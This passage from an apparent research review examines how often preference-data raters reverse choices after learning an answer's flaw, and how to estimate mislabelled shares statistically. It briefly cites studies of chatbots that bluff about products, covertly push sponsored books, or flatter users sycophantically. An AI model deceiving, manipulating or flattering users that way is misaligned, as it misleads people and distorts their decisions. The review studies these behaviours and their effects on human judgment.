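The share who kept their book fell in all four versions of the study that used a chatbot. In the versions where the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share fell by about 5 percentage points. This is much smaller than the return rate in the shopping study, even though participants had learned that someone had tried to influence them.

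One reason is that sponsorship doesn't make a book worse, whereas a television without the required resolution has actually failed its buyer.

The two figures also have different denominators. The 5 points are a net change among all participants, including those who had no sponsored book to give up because they had picked an unsponsored one or already taken the dollar. If, say, half of the participants had initially kept a sponsored book and no one else changed their choice, a fall of 5 points would mean that 10% of that half reversed. Some people may also have decided to keep a sponsored book they had first turned down, which would hide further reversals.

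Unlike the satisfaction ratings, this experiment had participants choose between two options twice, but the options were a book and a dollar, not two answers. No group repeated the choice without the explanation, so some of the small drop may have come from the ordinary inconsistency of people choosing twice.

### Annotators who judge their own labels

Two studies from 2024 asked annotators to reconsider their own earlier labels. These studies predate today's models and concern labels about what a text means, not preferences between answers. They are still useful because they examined individual labels, while the studies above mostly report averages.

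In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) set out to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators, including one of the researchers, read 500 pairs of sentences and decided for each pair whether the first sentence showed that the second was true, showed that it was false, or did neither. They could give a pair more than one label but had to write a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons.

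At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and reasons, including her own, without names attached. She then judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Annotators upheld 1,712 of their own reasons, or 88.6%, and either rejected the other 11.4% or said they didn't know. They stood by 94% of their "neither" labels, but only 84% of their "true" labels and 82% of their "false" ones, so they evidently found it harder on a second reading to defend a claim that the text settled the matter.

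One pair of sentences shows two kinds of reversal. The first sentence says that an item might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator had marked the second sentence as true and mentioned a price of 5 dollars, apparently after misreading the cents. On review, all four annotators, including that one, rejected the label. Another had marked the sentence as false because the text "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". She later rejected her own reasoning, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two other annotators still found her reasoning acceptable.

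Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if none of the annotators who gave it stands by it. If three people mark a sentence as false and one still defends that choice later, the label is legitimate. The 500 pairs had 878 distinct labels, counting a label once even if several people gave it, and 129 of them (14.7%) were errors. Much like a debriefing study, this definition is based on the annotators' own judgment. An outside expert might have called more labels wrong, or different ones.

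It isn't clear that the annotators' reasons caused the changes. Nobody judged their old labels again without seeing what the others had written, and annotators could have changed their minds or forgotten their thinking in the month between judgments. The second question also differed from the first, because it asked whether a reason made sense, and an annotator could say yes to several conflicting labels. That probably made it easier to uphold an old label than to pick it again.

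Conformity is another possible explanation. The labels that nobody defended came from at most 1.7 annotators each on average, while the surviving labels came from at least 2.3. An unusual label may simply be wrong, but an annotator who saw that she was alone may also have given in to the majority, even though she didn't know who had written what. This would be a good reason for a debriefing study to show raters a fact and its source without telling them how other people voted.

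### Contradictions that one annotator missed

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, two of the researchers labelled 222 examples from existing datasets, marking whether a short text was factually consistent with a source. These were difficult cases, drawn from examples where AI models disagreed with the original label. Each researcher first worked alone, without seeing the original label or the models' answers, and then the two discussed their disagreements.

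The raters initially agreed on 75.7% of the examples, and on 93.2% after discussing the rest. They resolved about 39 of roughly 54 disagreements, so at least 39 of their 444 individual labels changed, or about 9%.

Most changes were to "inconsistent", after one researcher pointed out a contradiction. Such contradictions can be as small as one added word. In an example from one dataset, a man is born with "his twin Charles" in the source but with "his twin father Charles" in the supposed paraphrase. The two were originally labeled as equivalent.

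The pattern supports the idea that overlooked flaws cause many mistaken labels, since someone who has seen a contradiction can point it out for the other person to check. Less careful annotators miss even more flaws. Crowdworkers also labelled 400 examples, with three people on each. In 37.9% of the cases where all three judged a text consistent, both the original label and the final corrected label were "inconsistent". More votes would not necessarily have exposed these errors.

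However, the 9% is not a reversal rate. The researchers discussed only the examples they disagreed on, so a contradiction that both had missed would never have come up. They were also colleagues trying to reach agreement, which gave them a reason to compromise. And the study had no comparison in which one of them argued for a contradiction that didn't exist.

### Why the results are so far apart

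Averaging these figures into a general reversal rate would be misleading. In the shopping study, a requirement left people almost no choice in their second answer, whereas people in the book study learned of a motive they could reasonably ignore. The labelling studies also started with all or most of the annotators' work, much of which was sound, so their reversal rates would have been low even if every real mistake had led to a reversal.

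The paracetamol example falls between the television and the book. A dangerous dose is a serious failure in an answer about medicine, but nobody has told the rater that the dose must decide her choice. Reversals would probably be more common than after a disclosure of sponsorship, but we can't tell from these studies how much more common.

No study below has both a control group that repeats its judgment without new information and one that responds to a sham reveal. The shopping study comes closest to having the first, because its more truthful chatbot provides a comparison for the effect of being asked twice.

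| Study | What the researchers revealed | What they asked again | Reversal or change | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, bluffing chatbot | Whether the product met the requirement | Satisfaction; buyers could also return the product | Rating 3.74 → 2.65; 64% regret | Customers of a more truthful chatbot: rating 3.69 → 3.71; 23% regret |
| Smith and colleagues, no warnings | The chatbot's hidden aim | Five ratings of its advice | Accuracy 4.91 → 3.93; plan to act 4.24 → 3.63 | A group with earlier warnings, but none without the reveal |
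| Salvi and colleagues, persuasive chatbots | Which books were sponsored | Keep the book or take $1 | About 5 points fewer kept the book | None without the reveal |
| Weber-Genzel and colleagues | Other annotators' labels and reasons | Whether one's own label and reason make sense | 11.4% of labels not upheld | None |
| *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* | A colleague's view of disputed examples | The label | At least 9% of labels changed | None |

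## When raters keep the flawed answer

Suppose 100 raters pick the answer with the paracetamol overdose, read the NHS limit, and choose again. Seventy switch to the accurate answer and 30 do not. Some of those 30 might accept a dangerous dose for the sake of a friendly explanation, but others may have skimmed the correction, doubted it, or just wanted to finish the job. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's lottery experiment, participants left more than a third of their inconsistencies in place, probably for similarly mixed reasons.

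At least five explanations fit a kept choice, and each suggests a follow-up.

| Why the rater keeps answer A | Follow-up | Result that supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She values something else more, such as tone, completeness or brevity. | Offer answer A with the error corrected. | She moves to the corrected version. |
| She thinks the flaw is too small to matter. | Make the error more serious. | She switches once it is bad enough. |
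| She doesn't believe or understand the correction. | Ask her to restate it and say whether she accepts it. | She gets it wrong or rejects it. |
| She is defending her first verdict. | Show her a new pair and point out the error before she chooses. | She picks the accurate answer. |
| She doesn't care about the task. | Attach a real stake to the choice. | She switches when she has to live with the result. |

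A rater can have several of these reasons at once. Starting with the restatement makes sense, because a researcher can learn little from the other follow-ups if the rater misunderstood the correction.

### Asking for more than a second choice

For the restatement, the researcher hides the correction and asks the rater to write down what was wrong with answer A. "It allows twelve tablets but the limit is eight" is enough. If she writes that the answer was too long, her choice isn't evidence of how much the overdose matters to her. The researcher still needs to ask whether she accepts the NHS figure, because she can restate a correction she doesn't believe.

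The researcher can test whether the flaw seemed too small by showing raters who kept answer A a new version that allows twenty tablets. A rater who now switches had already weighed the error and judged four extra tablets tolerable. This works better than asking her how serious the error is. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators are more likely to find errors in an answer they dislike overall, and a rater who likes answer A may similarly be more likely to call its error minor.

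Giving different raters mild and serious errors from the start would be simpler, but people notice serious errors more often. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), participants detected 53% of answers with major errors and 29% of those with minor ones. They "liked" 71% of correct answers, 52% of those with minor errors and 34% of those with major errors. We can't tell how much of that decline came from minding serious errors more and how much from noticing them more often. Raters who miss a twenty-tablet limit may also be unusually careless, so comparing them with raters who miss a nine-tablet limit would be misleading.

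Wu and Aji (2023) ran into the same difficulty in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 everyday questions, some correct and some with planted errors, at lengths of about 50 or 100 words. In an answer about stress, for example, a minor error was advice to sleep for ten hours, and a major one was advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. Crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings can be used to estimate how often one answer would beat the other, counting a tie as half a win. By that calculation, crowdworkers would choose a correct long answer over a long one with several major errors only 59% of the time. They would choose the long answer with major errors over a correct short one 58% of the time.

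Nobody had told the crowdworkers about the errors, and Wu and Aji think they mostly didn't check, so the second figure doesn't necessarily show that people prefer length to truth. Twenty annotators with more education, who checked more carefully, would choose the correct short answer over the long one with major errors 69% of the time. Many crowdworkers might have chosen it too if they had been told about the errors.

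A rater may also keep answer A to protect her first verdict, out of pride or confirmation bias. To test this, the researcher can show her a new pair with the same trade-off and point out the error before she chooses. Perhaps one answer is friendly but gives the wrong dose of another medicine, while the other is flat but gives the right dose. She has no earlier verdict on this pair to defend, so if she picks the accurate answer, she was probably defending her verdict before, although she may also have worked out by now that the researcher cares about doses. Some people may be more prone to defending a verdict than others. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite earlier research in which people with a strong need for definite answers resisted new information more once they had formed a judgment. A short questionnaire measures this trait, so a debriefing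 study could check whether such people keep more of their original choices.

The last follow-up gives an indifferent rater a reason to care. Paying her to pick the accurate answer would reveal what the researcher wants her to value, so it is better to make her use what she picks. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did something like this with 1,500 people who made decisions about matters such as investments and gifts to strangers, often after talking to a chatbot. Participants then said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future decision, with real incentives attached to their replies. Raters in a debriefing study could similarly choose which of two chatbots will help them with their next paid task.

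### The same answer without the error

The corrected-version test is the most informative of these follow-ups because it removes the trade-off between friendliness and accuracy. In the original comparison, the rater has to choose between a friendly answer with the wrong dose and a flat answer with the right one. The researcher can give her an answer that is both friendly and accurate by changing only "twelve" to "eight" in answer A.

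The 30 raters who kept answer A now see three answers in random order: the original A, the corrected version, and answer B. The researcher asks again, "Which one do you prefer?" without labeling the corrected version. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Choice | Raters | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected answer A | 24 | They wanted the style and dropped the error as soon as they could. |
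| Original answer A | 4 | Style can't explain this. They may have disbelieved the correction, missed the change, or clicked carelessly. |
| Answer B | 2 | They changed their minds late or clicked carelessly. |

Raters therefore kept most of these labels because they liked friendly, well-organised answers, not because they preferred an excessive dose. A developer who wants to satisfy these raters should train the chatbot to write warmly and give the correct dose.

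The test shows that the 24 raters didn't want the error, but that doesn't entirely excuse them. When they had only two options, they chose a friendly answer with a dangerous dose over a flat one with a safe dose, so they may have given the error too little weight.

Offering the corrected version also can't rule out that raters were defending their first verdict. It is almost the answer they originally picked, so they could switch to it without admitting much of a mistake. A new pair of answers would still test that better. Some raters may also be attracted to any new option, so a comparison group should see answer A with the overdose left in and only a meaningless change, such as "rest and water" in place of "water and rest". If many people in that group switch to the new version, the corrected dose may not be what attracted the others.

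The 70 raters who switched to answer B should take the test too. If 50 of them prefer the corrected answer A to answer B, those 50 also liked the friendly style, and their first labels contained useful information about style even though they were mistaken about the dose.

Some errors are harder to remove. For example, a rater may like an answer because it lists five solutions to a problem, even though one of them doesn't exist. Deleting the false one makes the answer less complete, so the researcher should replace it with a real solution of about the same length.

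### Do people want false answers?

In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria came close to concluding that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. Their four experiments had 300 participants in total, each paid $0.50. Participants learned which statements were true or false before they chose, so the design resembles the informed-first group in a debriefing study.

The researchers compared a text that had its true and false statements marked to the same text unmarked. They also compared a confident false answer to an admission that the model didn't know. They ran each comparison once as a plain choice and once with a task in which participants had to verify a sentence. Participants who got the verification wrong had to wait 30 seconds.

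| Preference | Plain choice | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text over marked text | about 60% | 51% |
| Confident falsehood over admission of ignorance | about 70% | 68% |

The first row is weak evidence that participants prefer false statements, because both versions contained the same ones. The markings also cluttered the text, and some participants said the unmarked version was neater. Someone who already knows which statements are false gains nothing from seeing them marked. When participants had to verify a sentence, the markings became more useful, and the preference for unmarked text almost disappeared.

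The second row is harder to dismiss, since most participants chose an answer they knew was false. But they had no correct answer to choose, so the result may reflect how much people dislike a chatbot that gives no answer. With so little money at stake, participants also had little reason to consider what use a false answer would be, and may have picked the reply that looked more like an answer.

Nahar and colleagues also included correct answers. Their 599 participants each read replies to 18 questions, and most saw a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and the two together averaged about 1.9 points more than refusals, so false answers scored roughly 1.6 points above refusals. Participants also rated the false answers 0.82 points lower for accuracy, so they had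 noticed at least some of the errors.

This is consistent with people wanting a correct answer most and a refusal least. It doesn't show what they would choose if they knew which answers were false, because nobody told them while they were rating. The wording of the refusals probably mattered too. The basic version was a curt "I'm unable to answer that question." When refusals were rare, adding a brief reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, which was still low.

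Participants in the experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues also said they valued accuracy. Such statements deserve some scepticism. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated chatbot answers. On average, participants rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 88.7 out of 100, just behind helpfulness. Yet among answers to the same question, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

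The participants may still have been sincere. They perceived longer answers as more factual, so some may have rewarded length because they believed they were rewarding accuracy. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were true. They estimated factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words, so a false answer with many specific details would score highly.

Specific requests predicted ratings better than general priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. So when a rater keeps the flawed answer, asking "What would you change about this answer?" is probably more useful than asking "Do you care about accuracy?" For example, a rater who says she would correct the dose has described the corrected version before seeing it.

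### Programmers who preferred wrong answers

An older study shows why it matters whether a rater likes an answer's style or is misled by it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers people wrote on the website Stack Overflow. The programmers could search the web and run the code, but had only 20 minutes, enough for about five questions each. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained errors. They failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers as incorrect.

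The 77% sounds worse than it is, because Kabir and colleagues had picked eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. If programmers had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong. They chose ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance. The answers also came from GPT-3.5, which is now years out of date.

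In interviews, ten of the 12 programmers said that correctness was the main reason for their preferences. But when the researchers asked why they had missed errors, seven said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had made them believe the answers. Four liked the polite, structured language for its own sake, and one said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

A programmer who was fooled by a fluent explanation should switch answers after learning that the code doesn't work. One who values the explanation might keep the flawed answer and fix the code himself, which could be reasonable. The researchers discussed missed errors with the programmers but didn't ask them to choose again, so we don't know how many would have kept the wrong answers.

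### When agreement is the flaw

The corrected-version test is harder when people like the flaw itself. This can happen with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them when they shouldn't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced they had been in the right.

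*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot after talking to it, a neutral one and a challenging one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. They seem to have valued something else more, although nobody had told them that one chatbot was set up to agree with them.

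Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested what happens when people know that a chatbot may be sycophantic. They had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The strongest version added that this could harm their relationships and well-being. The warnings reduced trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but they didn't detectably change how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

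The contrast is less clear than the title suggests. The strongest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The evidence for a contrast is better for willingness to make amends, where the same warning's estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

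A rater may understand a disclosure, believe it, and lower her opinion of the chatbot without re-examining what it told her. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings may not feel personally relevant. In a debriefing study, a researcher who wants to give a rater a fair chance to reconsider should therefore point to the sentence that flattered her and explain what it left out.

Another recent experiment seems to show that people penalise accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (November 2026) compared an "objective" assistant, instructed to judge claims on their merits, with an unmodified assistant and two sycophantic ones. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers on a factual test, the objective assistant finished with 82% correct, the unmodified one with 60%, and the most sycophantic one with 9%. Yet people who discussed policy questions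 with the assistants were less satisfied with the objective one than with the unmodified one (an average of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41), and found it less respectful and less trustworthy.

But the accuracy scores and the satisfaction ratings came from different tasks. The 200 participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, so they had no correct answers to reject. All four assistants were about equally accurate on ordinary factual questions asked without pressure. Naveed and Fain say their results don't show that people knowingly prefer incorrect answers.

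People don't seem to want unlimited flattery, either. The two sycophantic assistants scored no higher than the unmodified one, which already agreed with users a great deal. Conlon and Schwardmann found that making an already sycophantic chatbot more sycophantic lowered its ratings for usefulness and enjoyment. It also seemed to make people less willing to use the chatbot again, though the evidence for that was weaker.

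Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether participants disliked the objective assistant's disagreement or how it was expressed, because their instructions changed both. A corrected version of a sycophantic reply would separate the two. Suppose a user asks whether he was right to shout at his sister, and a chatbot warmly assures him that he was. The corrected reply would be just as warm and attentive but would tell him that he owes her an apology. If he prefers that reply after seeing both, he wanted kindness. If he stays with the original, he may have wanted agreement, or he may believe that he was right to shout, a belief that researchers can't correct by looking up a fact.

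## Estimating what share of preference labels are mistakes

A reversal rate describes only the raters who picked a flawed answer. To decide whether to trust a dataset, a developer needs to know what share of all its labels are mistakes. Estimating that share from the reversal rate requires a multiplication, a subtraction, and an assumption about the labels that couldn't be tested.

Software can estimate the share of mistaken labels more easily. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five preference datasets. It flagged 1.44% of the labels in one dataset and 47.77% in another. But Cleanlab flags labels that don't fit the pattern a model has learned from the rest of the data, so it can mistake an unusual taste for an error and miss errors that most raters make.

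### From a reversal rate to a share of the dataset

Let f be the share of all labels that are exposed. Let r be the share of exposed labels that raters reverse after the reveal, and t the share that they reverse in the re-ask arm. Then:

- share of all labels taken back after the reveal = f × r
- share taken back because of the truth = f × (r − t)
- share kept after the reveal = f × (1 − r)

The following numbers are invented. A researcher draws 2,000 labels at random from a dataset. For 600 of them, checkers find a verifiable flaw in one of the two answers. Raters had picked the sound answer in 360 of these cases and the flawed one in 240, so f is 12%. The researcher randomly assigns half of these 240 labels to the reveal arm and half to the re-ask arm. After the reveal, raters reverse 72 of 120 labels, so r is 60%. When only asked again, they reverse 24 of the other 120, so t is 20%.

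| Quantity | Calculation | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 240 / 2,000 | 12% |
| Taken back after the reveal | 12% × 60% | 7.2% |
| Taken back even without a reveal | 12% × 20% | 2.4% |
| Taken back because of the truth | 12% × (60% − 20%) | 4.8% |
| Kept after the reveal | 12% × (100% − 60%) | 4.8% |

The last two figures match only by coincidence. The 4.8% of choices that raters kept doesn't measure how many people prefer the flaw, because raters can keep a choice for several reasons.

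With only 120 labels in each arm, chance matters. The standard error of r − t is

√( r(1 − r)/120 + t(1 − t)/120 ) = 5.8 percentage points

so the 95% confidence interval for r − t runs from about 29 to 51 points. Multiplying by 12% gives a range of about 3.4% to 6.2% of all labels. This treats f as exactly 12%, although f is also an estimate. Allowing for that widens the range only slightly, to between 3.3% and 6.3%.

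Subtracting t may remove too much. Some raters who would have changed their answer anyway had probably also missed the flaw, so their labels were mistaken. If all of them had missed it and every reversal was sincere, 7.2% of labels would have depended on a missed fact, rather than 4.8%.

### The labels nobody could test

Of the exposed labels, which make up 12% of the dataset, 60% are wrong. In another 18% of the dataset, the raters had picked the sound answer, so the flaw did not lead them to the wrong choice. For the remaining 1,400 labels, or 70%, the checkers found nothing they could use in a reveal. Anywhere from none to all of these could be mistakes, so the mistaken share of the whole dataset could be anywhere from 7.2% to 77.2%.

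These limits hold if every reversal is a mistake and every kept choice is a real preference. Counting only the reversals caused by seeing the truth gives limits of 4.8% and 74.8%. Either way, the limits are 70 percentage points apart, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't narrow the gap. Two million labels would give the researcher almost exact values for f, r and t, but no information about the untested 70%.

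Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data and some credible assumptions restrict a quantity to a range without fixing its value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises researchers who report exact figures instead of such ranges, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". One version is "wishful extrapolation", which uses untenable assumptions to extend a result beyond the data. Applying the 60% to the whole dataset would be an example.

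Still, a range from 7% to 77% isn't much use to a developer. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran used worst-case ranges like this one in the 1950s for surveys with missing answers, but abandoned them because they were often so wide. A better approach, which Molinari (2020) recommends in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, is to start with what the data alone imply, then add assumptions and report how each changes the range.

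| Assumption about the 1,400 untested labels | Mistaken share, counting all reversals | Counting only reversals due to the truth | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% to 77.2% | 4.8% to 74.8% | |
| 800 of them contain no factual claims and no mistakes. | 7.2% to 37.2% | 4.8% to 34.8% | A rater can misread a poem or overlook an instruction. |
| They are mistaken no more often than tested labels. | 7.2% to 24% | 4.8% to 16% | Flaws that checkers can't find may fool more raters. |
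| They are mistaken exactly as often as tested labels. | 24% | 16% | Tested labels mostly concern facts, while many others concern taste. |
| None of them is mistaken. | 7.2% | 4.8% | A claim that nobody can check may still be false. |

If raters would take back 60% of the 240 exposed labels, then 144 of the 600 tested labels are mistakes, which gives the 24% estimate.

The second assumption in the table is the easiest to defend, because the researcher can check much of it by reading the answers. The third, that untested labels are no worse than tested ones, could easily be wrong. A checker can catch a mistaken drug dose by looking up the right one in a reliable source, but an answer about an obscure medical condition may contain an error that neither the rater nor the checker can recognise.

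A researcher might use expert opinion to classify the untested labels, counting a label as a mistake if experts prefer the other answer. But experts have tastes of their own, and the resulting estimate depends heavily on how ties are handled. When Jha applied several rules for ties to the MultiPref comparisons, the share on which experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

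Spending more on a random sample of the untested labels is probably better. If specialists found a usable flaw in 20 of every 100 pairs that the first checkers gave up on, the untestable share would fall from 70% to 56%. The researcher could then debrief the raters who picked those flawed answers.

### Why some exposed labels correct themselves

In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton noticed regression to the mean in height: the children of tall or short parents tend to be closer to average than their parents. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* gives the example of blood pressure. Patients with an unusually high first reading will, on average, have a lower second one, partly because some of them were having a bad day. If a doctor treats everyone who had a high reading, the patients will seem to improve even if the treatment does nothing.

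Exposed labels resemble those high readings, because the researcher selects them by the rater's first answer, and some of those answers were slips.

Suppose that 30% of raters truly lean toward the flawed answer, and that each judgment has a 20% chance of contradicting the rater's true leaning. (A 20% error rate would produce the 32% rate of mismatched repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* if every mismatch were a reversal.) If the researcher asks 1,000 raters twice and reveals nothing, the results are as follows.

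| True leaning | First choice | Raters | Switch when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer | Flawed answer | 240 | 48 |
| Sound answer | Flawed answer (a slip) | 140 | 112 |
| Flawed answer | Sound answer (a slip) | 60 | 48 |
| Sound answer | Sound answer | 560 | 112 |

Of the 1,000 raters, 320 (32%) switch, but the rate is higher among those who first picked the flawed answer, at 160 of 380 (42%).

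A researcher who measured wavering across all labels would therefore subtract 32% instead of the correct 42%. Even if the reveal had no effect, the researcher would conclude that it had corrected 10% of the exposed labels, or almost 4% of all labels. That is nearly as large as the whole effect in the 2,000-label example. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people can easily mistake this kind of drift for the effect of a programme unless they have an equivalent comparison group. In a debriefing study, that group consists of other exposed labels, so t has to be measured on them.

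The problem is worse when the flaw is obvious. If only 10% of raters lean toward the flawed answer, 26% still pick it the first time, mostly by accident, and 62% of those labels reverse without any new information. A study of obvious flaws with no control group could report a high reversal rate just because raters had clicked the wrong button. The researcher should also compare r and t on the same kinds of pairs, because t can vary greatly with the difficulty of the choice.

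### Correcting for slips and compliance

#### When the second answer is noisy

Subtracting t accounts for raters who would have switched anyway, but raters can also slip when they judge the second time. Some who now prefer the sound answer will click on the flawed one, and vice versa.

Let q be the share of exposed raters who really prefer the sound answer after the reveal. Let e be the chance that a rater's choice comes out opposite to her preference. The observed reversals come from raters who prefer the sound answer and choose it correctly, plus raters who prefer the flawed answer and slip:

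r = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

Solving for q gives

q = (r − e) / (1 − 2e)

The re-ask arm provides an estimate of e. If slips are equally likely in both directions, a share e(1 − e) of all raters who judge a pair will pick the flawed answer first and the sound one second, however many truly prefer either. In the invented study, 20% of the 240 exposed labels would reverse on re-asking. That is 48 of the 600 testable labels, or 8%, which makes e about 9%. The corrected figure is then

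q = (0.60 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.18) = 62%

This is only slightly more than 60%, but q still includes raters who already preferred the sound answer and slipped the first time. Applying the same formula to the re-ask arm, with t in place of r, puts that group at 13%. Seeing the truth therefore changed the preference behind about 49% of exposed labels, up from 40% before the correction. As a share of the whole dataset, the estimate rises from 4.8% to 5.9%, because slips had hidden some of the real changes of mind.

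The correction is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use it to correct the scores that AI judges give. Their version allows the two kinds of error to differ. For a debriefing study, it becomes

q = (r − b) / (1 − a − b)

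Here, a is the chance that a rater who now prefers the sound answer still picks the flawed one, and b is the chance that a rater who now prefers the flawed answer picks the sound one. The two could differ a lot if pride keeps raters from switching. If a were 20% and b were 5%, q would be 73%.

Both versions assume that errors in the second answer are independent of errors in the first, which is doubtful if a rater remembers her choice or sees a reminder of it. They also assume that a rater makes errors at the same rate with and without a correction on the screen, and that she has a definite preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that some labels don't reflect any preference. The 20% reversal rate in the re-ask arm could come from 40% of raters answering at random while the rest make no errors. A third round of questions would help distinguish these cases.

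Small errors in e can also have large effects. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If e is 9%, an error of one point in r changes q by 1.2 points, but if e is 45%, it changes q by 10 points. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used this type of correction to estimate how often AI systems recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, an error rate used in the correction came from only three labels of missing items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

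A researcher can avoid such absurd results by estimating e from enough labels and including its uncertainty in the final range. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval, for example, combines the uncertainty in the main sample with the uncertainty in the data used to measure the judge's errors.

#### When raters go along with the correction

A similar formula corrects for compliance. Let c be the share who reverse after a sham reveal, and g the share who have a genuine reason to reverse after the real one. If everyone with a genuine reason switches, and a share c of the others switch too, then

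r = g + (1 − g)c, so g = (r − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose, for exposed labels like those in the invented study, 25% of raters reverse their preference after a sham reveal. Then g is 0.35 / 0.75, or 47%, which amounts to 5.6% of all labels.

Subtracting c from r would give 35%, or 4.2% of all labels. That would be correct if none of the obedient raters, the ones who would have switched after any criticism, also had a genuine reason to switch. The formula gives 47% because it assumes that obedient raters had a genuine reason as often as everyone else. If all of them had one, g would be 60%. We can't tell from the study's data how many did, so g could be anywhere from 35% to 60%.

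The estimate of c is also not entirely reliable, because a sham reveal about a trivial flaw probably understates compliance. If the real compliance rate for an overdose were 40%, g would be only 33%.

A researcher should not apply both corrections one after the other, because c already includes some ordinary wavering.

### Clustered raters and unequal samples

The confidence interval for the 2,000-label example assumes that the labels are independent. That is probably false if a few raters supplied most of them. A rater who accepts one correction may accept them all, so ten labels from one rater provide less evidence than ten labels from ten different raters.

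Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the Kish design effect to measure this loss:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here, n is the number of labels in each cluster (for example, all the labels from one rater), and ρ is the correlation between labels in the same cluster, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. Dividing the total number of labels by D gives the effective sample size.

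If 12 raters each supply ten of the 120 labels in an arm, and ρ is 0.1, then D is 1.9, and the 120 labels carry about as much information as 63 independent labels. With the same clustering in both arms, the estimated share of labels that raters reversed because they saw the truth would range from about 2.9% to 6.7%, compared with 3.4% to 6.2% without clustering.

Large clusters reduce the effective number of independent raters much more. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and a correlation of 0.1 makes them equivalent to about 48 independent raters. They chose 0.1 as an example because nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

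Labels also cluster by pair. If 20 people judge the same paracetamol answers, their reversals all depend on how alarming that particular error is. A study with six pairs and 20 raters for each could therefore measure those six errors accurately but reveal little about errors in general. A better design uses many pairs and many raters, with only a few labels from each, and divides each rater's exposed labels between the arms. The researcher can calculate the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole raters and whole pairs instead of single labels.

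A researcher who has oversampled suspect labels also needs to weight the results. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 suspect labels and 90,000 others, and the researcher samples 1,000 of each. If raters take back 180 of the suspect labels and 20 of the others, the sample contains 200 reversals in 2,000 labels, or 10%. But each suspect label represents ten in the dataset, while each of the others represents 90. The correct estimate is

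(180 × 10 + 20 × 90) / 100,000 = 3.6%

Half of that estimate comes from 20 reversals among the ordinary labels. If there had been 30 by chance, the estimate would be 4.5%. Even with the right weights, the overall rate depends heavily on the ordinary labels, the part of the sample with the fewest mistakes.

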